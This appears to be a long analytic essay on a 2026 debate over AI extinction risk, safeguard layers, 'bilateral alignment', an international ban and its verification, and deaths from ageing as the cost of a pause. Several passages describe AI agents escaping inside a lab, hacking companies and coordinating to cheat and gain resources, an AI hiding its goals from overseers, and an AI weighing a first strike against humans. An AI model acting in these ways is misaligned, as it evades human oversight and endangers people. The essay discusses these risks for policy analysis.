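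The sharpest exchange about goals was over evolution. Sandberg pointed out that natural selection favoured only reproduction and yet "totally lost control" of humans, whose goals turned out far richer, and he suggested that the same might happen with AI. Yudkowsky thought nature wonderful but also horrifying, and didn't want to bet on a blind process. Sandberg's example also supports Yudkowsky's case. If selection for one thing reliably produced creatures that want other things, then training an AI to be helpful may produce an AI that wants something else, and people would lose control of it as natural selection lost control of humans.

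### Layers of imperfect safeguards

Sandberg accepted that nobody can prove a messy system perfectly safe, but thought that enough layers of protection could make it approximately safe. In this "Swiss cheese" model, an accident needs a hole in every slice. Yudkowsky answered that his book's title doesn't say a superintelligence might possibly kill you. Sandberg then conceded that the layers will eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could build enough of them.

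How long it takes for a failure to get through every layer depends on how often something tests them. If each of three independent layers stops 90 per cent of failures, one failure in a thousand gets through. With a thousand failures a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. Two more such layers cut this to 1 per cent a year, which still adds up to 26 per cent over thirty years. Safeguards like these are very good if people survive the failures and patch the holes, but not if no one survives the first complete failure. An intelligent opponent can also study the layers and wait until it finds holes that line up, rather than testing them at random.

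Events later in 2026 gave each side some support. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Swarms of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Several layers of safeguards had evidently failed for months. More had asked why separate AIs would behave alike, and many of these agents did, though agents at one company presumably have similar training. On the other hand, people discovered the activity, stopped it and investigated, and humanity survived. Sandberg's model should work this way while the systems are still weak enough to stop.

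Sandberg also distinguished threats by who can deal with them. Nuclear weapons need control from the top, because no market protects a city from a bomb. Computer viruses can be left to antivirus companies and friendly hackers, who more or less keep up with them. He suggested that AI is somewhere in between. Prisco reports a similar proposal for a "technological immune system" in place of total control, with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AIs.

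Such defences have to arrive in time. According to Stellar Moments, Sandberg himself said he had come close to making a bioweapon with the help of a language model, presumably on paper, and a biosecurity researcher who had at first been dismissive went pale on hearing what else Sandberg had been reading. Yudkowsky cited his joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. If the minimum were 160 today, about 250,000 people would meet it, rising to nearly 11 million in twenty-two and a half years, when it would be 145.

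### Bilateral alignment

The most distinctively transhumanist idea of the day was "bilateral alignment", in which humans take some account of what AIs prefer instead of only demanding obedience. Stellar Moments credits it to Vita-More. Prisco reports the idea without naming a speaker, and it might have come from Watson's opening commentary. Vita-More at least holds a similar idea, since her page lists "bidirectional alignment" as a subject for a follow-up discussion with More, Voss, Ben Goertzel and others.

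As Stellar Moments reports the argument, AI systems express preferences, and that may be enough to give them some moral claim on us, whether or not they are conscious. There is also a selfish reason to make concessions to them, since all relationships involve some leeway and people stop wanting to trade with anyone who takes everything they can get. In Prisco's version, AIs that people treat as slaves will find ways to free themselves, so coexistence should rest on trade and mutual concessions.

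*Against Coercion* (2026) develops the selfish reason with a thought experiment. You wake up as a highly intelligent being, and your designers tell you to adopt their values or be destroyed. The author would feel anger, fear and above all mistrust, and so proposes a contract that benefits both sides. This reaction comes from human psychology, as the paper acknowledges, and an AI might not share it. But an AI with any goals would have a reason to hide them from someone who threatened to destroy it for having them.

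*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also favours cooperation, but it cites the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's argument that humans and AIs could go to war out of mutual vulnerability even if both were well disposed. Suppose peace is worth 10 to each side, striking first is worth 6, and being struck is worth 0. A side that puts the chance of an attack at p expects 10 × (1 − p) from keeping the peace, so it strikes if p is above 40 per cent, even though both sides prefer peace.

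Concessions help in this example. If they raise the value of peace to 15, each side will tolerate a 60 per cent chance of being attacked before it strikes. But if the AI grows so strong that striking first is worth 14 to it, it will tolerate only about 7 per cent. Bilateral alignment therefore works best between rough equals. Like Hanson's reliance on trade and law, it becomes less reliable as one side grows stronger, because that side has less reason to keep the bargain.

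Another difficulty is that companies shape the preferences they would be asked to respect. A company can train a model to say that it loves its work, or that it wants more computing power. People who bargain with an AI need to know which of its stated preferences are real, but they can't easily tell because the AI is a black box.

### Enhanced humans and emulated brains

Yudkowsky did see one way forward, in whole brain emulation, the technology that would produce Hanson's ems. Sandberg, who has long worked on it, admitted that it would be slow, messy and expensive, but said the result would start with human quirks and human values. Yudkowsky preferred this to any other option. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one of their number, watch what changed, and carefully work their way up until they could solve the alignment problem.

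His reason is that many humans start out friendly, and others can tell whether they stay friendly as they are made smarter, whereas training a small AI to say the right things doesn't show what it will do when it is much smarter. In an August 2026 debate with Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, he said that current human institutions could not align a superintelligence. Irving strongly disagreed (*Transcript*, published by LessWrong member gustaf in November 2026). If Yudkowsky is right, perhaps only smarter humans could align one.

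Yudkowsky was discussing merging with AI, which Vita-More favours, in the part of Prisco's account where he sounds sceptical of enhancement. Merging is quite different from enhancement because it could put a system whose workings are opaque inside a person's head.

Other transhumanists have begun to distinguish enhancing humans from creating new kinds of mind. James Hughes, who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, spent fifteen years arguing with the bioethicist Nick Agar, who feared that radically enhanced people would become a hostile alien overclass. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) now writes that this fear is a weak argument against gradual, democratic enhancement but a strong one against completely alien machine minds.

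This route needs a lot of time, and a ban might hinder it. Sandberg expects emulation to become feasible partly because AI is making data centres cheaper. Emulating brains would also take a lot of computing power, so any treaty limiting large computers would need an exception for it, and someone would have to check that people using the exception were not training an AI.

### Enforcing a ban by force

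Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who built AI despite an agreement not to. He described a future in which the United States and China agree that nobody may build it, North Korea does so anyway, and the two powers destroy its data centres with conventional bombs because they are "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". According to Prisco, Yudkowsky would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

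The book's website gives the reasoning in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* A government that understood the danger would not want to cheat, since its leaders would die too. Even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. A leader who did not believe in the danger would still face a coalition that did, as long as its members made perfectly clear beforehand that they would use force. The precedent is the effort to stop nuclear proliferation, including the limited American strike on Iran in June 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares think that another eighty years without a catastrophe might well be enough.

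That precedent is mixed. North Korea built its bombs despite treaties and sanctions, and no one has bombed it since, because it could retaliate. The argument about incentives also depends on governments coming to share Yudkowsky's near-certainty. A leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of enormous power and a 5 per cent chance of death might take the gamble, as the website concedes.

People still argue about whether this is violent talk. After someone attacked Sam Altman's property in 2026, the engineer John Alioto said Yudkowsky's words had helped create the climate for it. Shapira disagreed in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, saying Yudkowsky was only explaining how any strictly enforced treaty has to work. Shapira is right about what Yudkowsky proposed, whatever its effect on some readers, because states enforce agreements by force, which private people may not do.

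Sandberg thought the treaty was less far-fetched than it sounds, because dull hundred-page documents that hardly anyone reads strongly influence what governments do. He worried more about detection, because enriching uranium takes enormous plants, while AI is becoming more efficient and needs less and less equipment.

### What verification would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute that would ban any training run using more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would start well below the frontier, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

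Inspectors would have to find the chips that already exist, track every new one, and check what owners do with them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are common AI chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, which leaves inspectors plenty of time to find it.

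But better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If research continued at that rate, the limits would soon stop working.

| Years after signing | Operations needed to match a 10^24 run today | Treaty rule | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | At the limit | 4 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | 5 months |
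| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 18 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | None | 6 days |

Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research. Checking for banned research is much harder than counting chips, since an idea can fit in a notebook. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to check what those people are working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to do this, including ways to detect covert projects.

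Some of the tools for verifying a pause already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres, modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as possible now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The most demanding kind of audit, which would look for active deception, is not yet feasible. The full version of the draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), admits that owners could probably use security flaws in current chips to evade monitoring. Verifying that nobody is using an existing AI for forbidden research is also much harder than verifying that nobody is training a new one. This has become more difficult since the draft appeared, because the models of late 2026 already do a good deal of AI research.

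*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, one of which contains up to a hundred measures. Governments have been slower, but world leaders called for pacing and coordination at the United Nations in September 2026. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation urgently needed practical solutions. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that lawmakers in Washington introduced a bill that week to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, the kind of central department More had warned against in 2023.

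### Whether a ban needs an authoritarian regime

More's main objection to a ban was political. He argued that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could prevent people from developing AI, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. He also said that a ban would lead to deaths, because AI might cure ageing.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that centralises computing, monitors training and tracks researchers. But they think the present course is more dangerous, because if a company did build a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries would limit abuse.

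The reply compares a ban with a race that one company wins outright. More and Hanson expect many competing companies, none of them far ahead, and in that case no small group would hold such power. The disagreement about freedom is therefore partly the old one about whether progress comes in a few large jumps. The draft's arrangements are also unlikely to reassure people who fear a world authority. The United States and China would initially run the executive council between them, so half of it would answer to the Chinese Communist Party, and the drafters want few members so that it can act quickly.

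Still, More's claim is too strong. Controls on uranium have lasted for decades without turning the countries that accept them into dictatorships, mainly because ordinary people have no use for uranium centrifuges. Similarly, few people own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. If the ban on research held, the authorities would have to watch data centres and some tens of thousands of specialists, which is intrusive but well short of a police state. But if the ban failed, they would eventually have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and call morally undesirable. More's fear would become more realistic with each year that forbidden research continued under a decades-long treaty.

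### Facts and values

Yudkowsky told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". This is mostly true of him and More. Both want long lives and greater minds, and More's own rules would let him support drastic restrictions if he thought superintelligence would certainly kill everyone.

In a later conversation with Prisco, More was again sceptical that language models will lead to superintelligence, though both men were impressed by AI's help with mathematical proofs and by self-driving taxis. His doubts weaken the case for urgency on both sides, because if superintelligence is far off, a ban would prevent less danger in the next few years but would also deprive people of fewer benefits.

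Prisco is harder to fit into Yudkowsky's description. He calls himself a hardline supporter of AI, believes that the future belongs to superintelligent machines, and wants people to treat them as conscious persons and as humanity's "mind children". He says thank you and goodbye to the AIs he uses, to get into the right frame of mind. He also liked Vita-More's remark that the four speakers were good people who had known one another for decades and still were not aligned. From this he concludes that some misalignment is unavoidable and may even drive progress. But the four speakers are about equally powerful and live under laws that protect each from the others, so their disagreements led only to a long argument on Zoom.

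## Deaths from ageing as the cost of delay, 2026

In the January debate, More argued that everyone alive is already dying, because ageing kills anyone who doesn't die of something else first. Advanced AI might find a way to prevent ageing, he argued, so a pause that delayed the cure would also kill people. He wanted to weigh these deaths against the risks of AI, just as his proactionary principle involves counting the harm done by any restriction.

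Mindplex reports that he described ageing as the extinction of every person now living. That is true in a sense, but ageing leaves people's children alive, and AI doom would not. Much of the disagreement about his argument is about how much this difference matters.

Transhumanists have wanted to defeat ageing from the beginning. More wrote his doctoral thesis on the nature of death, according to a London Futurists podcast. In May 2026 he told Prisco that biostasis, his word for preserving the dead for later revival, should be "Plan A" for anyone interested in the future, because medicine might not advance in time for their generation. Vita-More was more hopeful that month, saying on Prisco's *Turing Church podcast* that AI was solving mathematical problems that had held back nanotechnology, and that this could bring large advances in medicine.

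People outside the movement make the same argument. Merion West quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that AI will make people immortal, so "every month we delay its progress costs 5 million lives". About 5 million people die each month, but that figure includes deaths from war and car crashes, and Domingos treats a cure for ageing as certain.

### The price of six months

*Removing the pressure to rush* (Wood, 2026) uses a figure of about 100,000 deaths from ageing a day. At that rate, if a six-month pause delayed a cure for ageing by six months, about 18 million more people would die, or 0.22 per cent of the 8.2 billion now alive. Counting only people now alive, the expected number of lives saved would equal the number lost if the pause lowered the chance of extinction by 0.22 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.78 per cent.

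This assumes that AI will certainly bring a cure and that the whole delay carries over. More generally, the break-even reduction in risk is:

b = (D × L × c × s) / N

D is the number of deaths from ageing per day, L is the length of the pause in days, and N is the number of people alive. c is the chance that AI leads to a cure for ageing, and s is the delay to the cure as a fraction of the length of the pause. If a six-month pause delays the cure by three months, s is one half.

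| Length of pause | Chance of a cure (c) | Share carried over (s) | Expected deaths | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 100% | 18 million | 0.22 points |
| 6 months | 50% | 50% | 4.6 million | 0.06 points |
| 6 months | 10% | 50% | 0.9 million | 0.01 points |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 365 million | 4.5 points |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% | 91 million | 1.1 points |

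More's own views would lower some of these numbers. His doubts about language models suggest a lower c. If the hardware overhang he warned of in 2023 let labs catch up after a pause, much of the delay and many of the deaths would disappear. Slow clinical trials don't reduce the delay in the same way, because a five-year trial that starts six months late also ends six months late.

Doubts about the cure matter less if we count years of life instead of deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that people who kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old would live about another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 now. If the chance of a cure is 50 per cent, someone who dies of old age during the pause loses about 700 expected years and the average victim of extinction loses 720, so the break-even point stays at about 0.22 points. Even with a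 10 per cent chance, it falls only to 0.18, because a less likely cure reduces the years that people now alive can expect to lose to either the pause or extinction.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Nick Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that AI might cause extinction, so his 2026 paper surprised some of them. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He thinks Russian roulette is a bad comparison because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas without superintelligence about 170,000 people die each day from all causes.

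He begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without a launch, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise gives people 1,400 years, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because at a 99 per cent risk launching would leave people with an average of 14 years, fewer than they already have.

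A pause is a different choice, because people can still launch later. Bostrom assumes that safety research steadily reduces the risk, and finds that the delay that gives people the most years of life is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀, which he sets at 1/40, and m₁, which he sets at 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay at all. The formula gives these delays:

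| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If research makes little progress, waiting adds hardly any safety, and people die in the meantime. A short wait is enough if progress is rapid. The longest delays are justified when progress is moderate or the risk is very high.

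However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A death rate of 1/40 gives the right life expectancy, but it implies that 2.5 per cent of people, or about 200 million, die every year. The true number is about 62 million, because most people alive today are not yet old. With the true death rate, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. That is too long, because people grow older while they wait, but it shows that the best delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate.

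Bostrom's more elaborate models consider when a pause happens. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can test the finished system, so in many cases he favours building it quickly and then waiting a few months or years before deploying it widely. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the plan requires a company to hold back an extremely valuable product while its competitors catch up, and Bostrom says the leader is only a few months ahead.

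### Wood's third option

David Wood agrees that 100,000 deaths a day are horrific, but he rejects the choice between building superintelligence and accepting ageing. He thinks people could learn to reverse ageing with existing biotechnology and today's AI. He also suspects that people who have lost hope of a cure by ordinary means tolerate more risk from AI, so progress against ageing would reduce the pressure to rush towards superintelligence.

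Wood's evidence is to come from mice at the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, where he is part-time executive director. The foundation gives ordinary middle-aged mice several treatments at once to repair different kinds of damage, for example by clearing out worn-out cells. At 18 months old, these mice normally have about a year left, and the foundation wants to at least double that. In people, this would be like treating fifty-year-olds and seeing them live to 110 on average, instead of 80. In the first project, from 2023 to 2025, the benefits of four treatments added up but fell short of the goal. The second will use eight, and its pilot phase was under way in February 2026.

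Wood argues that researchers need data on such combinations more than they need a cleverer AI. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on structures that scientists had spent five decades collecting. The example also suits his argument because AlphaFold is a narrow system that doesn't raise fears of an AI takeover.

Another hopeful sign comes from a trial of rentosertib, a drug that researchers developed with the help of AI for a disease that scars the lungs. The Cryonics Society's news page covered the drug in September 2026. Six measures based on proteins in the blood suggested that patients who took it had become biologically younger. But they may simply have been less ill, and a younger reading does not show that they will live longer.

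Wood's own forecast is more modest than More's hopes. In his illustrative scenario, treatments available in 2040 make people biologically ten years younger, which postpones deaths without ending them. He is also asking for donations to his foundation, and many treatments that work in mice fail in people. His option would reduce the deaths from a pause only if ordinary research would find a cure about as soon as superintelligence would. If ordinary research has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, the expected deaths from a six-month pause fall from 18 million to about 13 million.

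Partial success could still justify a much longer wait. Bostrom imagines a treatment, available within five years, that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent. People could then wait fifty years for safer AI with about the same risk of death they now face in less than ten. There is also a case for such research whatever happens with AI. Kuruc and Manley call research into slowing ageing valuable and neglected, and think it would have enormous benefits under a wide range of ethical views.

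### Whose deaths count

The figure of 0.22 points is an average over people with very different interests. An 85-year-old has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying in the next six months, while a healthy ten-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.005 per cent chance. If both care only about their own survival and the cure is certain, the pause has to reduce the risk of extinction about a thousand times as much to be worthwhile for the 85-year-old as for the child. Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are badly off favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are more likely to die during a delay.

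In comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that, besides their own survival, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He added that love for one's children is a reason to delay superintelligence, but love for one's parents is a reason to hurry.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks Bostrom leaves out what people would agree to. He says most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk that AI kills everyone in exchange for a chance to live to a thousand. He would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds a superintelligence. This is a strong objection to one company making the decision, but it is less clear that it favours a pause over every alternative, since nobody has asked people to consent to dying of old age either.

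Average life expectancy is also a poor guide on its own. Bostrom notes that the risk in his first calculation could equally be read as the share of people who die. By the same arithmetic, it would then be worth building an AI that was certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity if it gave the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each.

Counting future generations changes the result most. Bostrom himself made the best-known case for counting them, in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". He estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses at least 100 trillion potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years and a delay uses up only a tiny part of that time, while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth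 a delay of 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of that time.

Much smaller numbers give a similar result. If only a hundred times today's population would ever live, counting them lowers the break-even point for a six-month pause from 0.22 points to about 0.002.

More's argument is therefore strongest for those who think that only existing people count, perhaps because someone who is never born has not lost anything. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately adopts this view and leaves future generations for later work. In a note opening the forum version, he says that work might never be done and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He regards concern for existing people as one part of a fuller ethical view. Haggstrom replies that Bostrom is still responsible for publishing this part of the analysis first, when AI executives might act on it.

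### Whether a pause would reduce the risk

More accepts some delay for the sake of safety, as he told Wood in 2023. If the measures he proposed at the time delayed a cure by a month, they would lead to 3 million deaths by the same reckoning. So his objection to a pause has to rest on both the deaths and his claim that a pause would bring little or no safety.

To break even, a six-month pause would have to cut the risk by 0.22 percentage points. That is more than half of the 0.38 per cent risk that the median superforecaster estimated in the study Hanson discussed, and it is hard to believe a pause would remove that much. It is only about a seventeenth of the median AI expert's estimate of 3.9 per cent. For anyone who puts the risk below 0.22 per cent, as Hanson may for foom, the pause can't break even on these assumptions, however well it works.

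A pause could also make things worse. Rival countries might ignore it, as More feared. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, and that a premature pause may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help. If a pause raised the risk of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points, it would add about 8 million expected deaths to the 18 million from ageing.

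The greatest danger for people alive today is that a temporary pause becomes permanent, as Hanson also fears. Without the cure, the average person would lose about 1,360 of the 1,400 years. Even a 1 per cent chance of this adds an expected loss more than four times that of the six-month delay itself, and raises the break-even point to about 1.2 percentage points. Neither the pause letter nor the 2025 statement against superintelligence sets a deadline for resuming. Anyone who signs the statement for the sake of people now alive therefore needs to believe either that the ban would end within their lifetimes or that the risk is very high.
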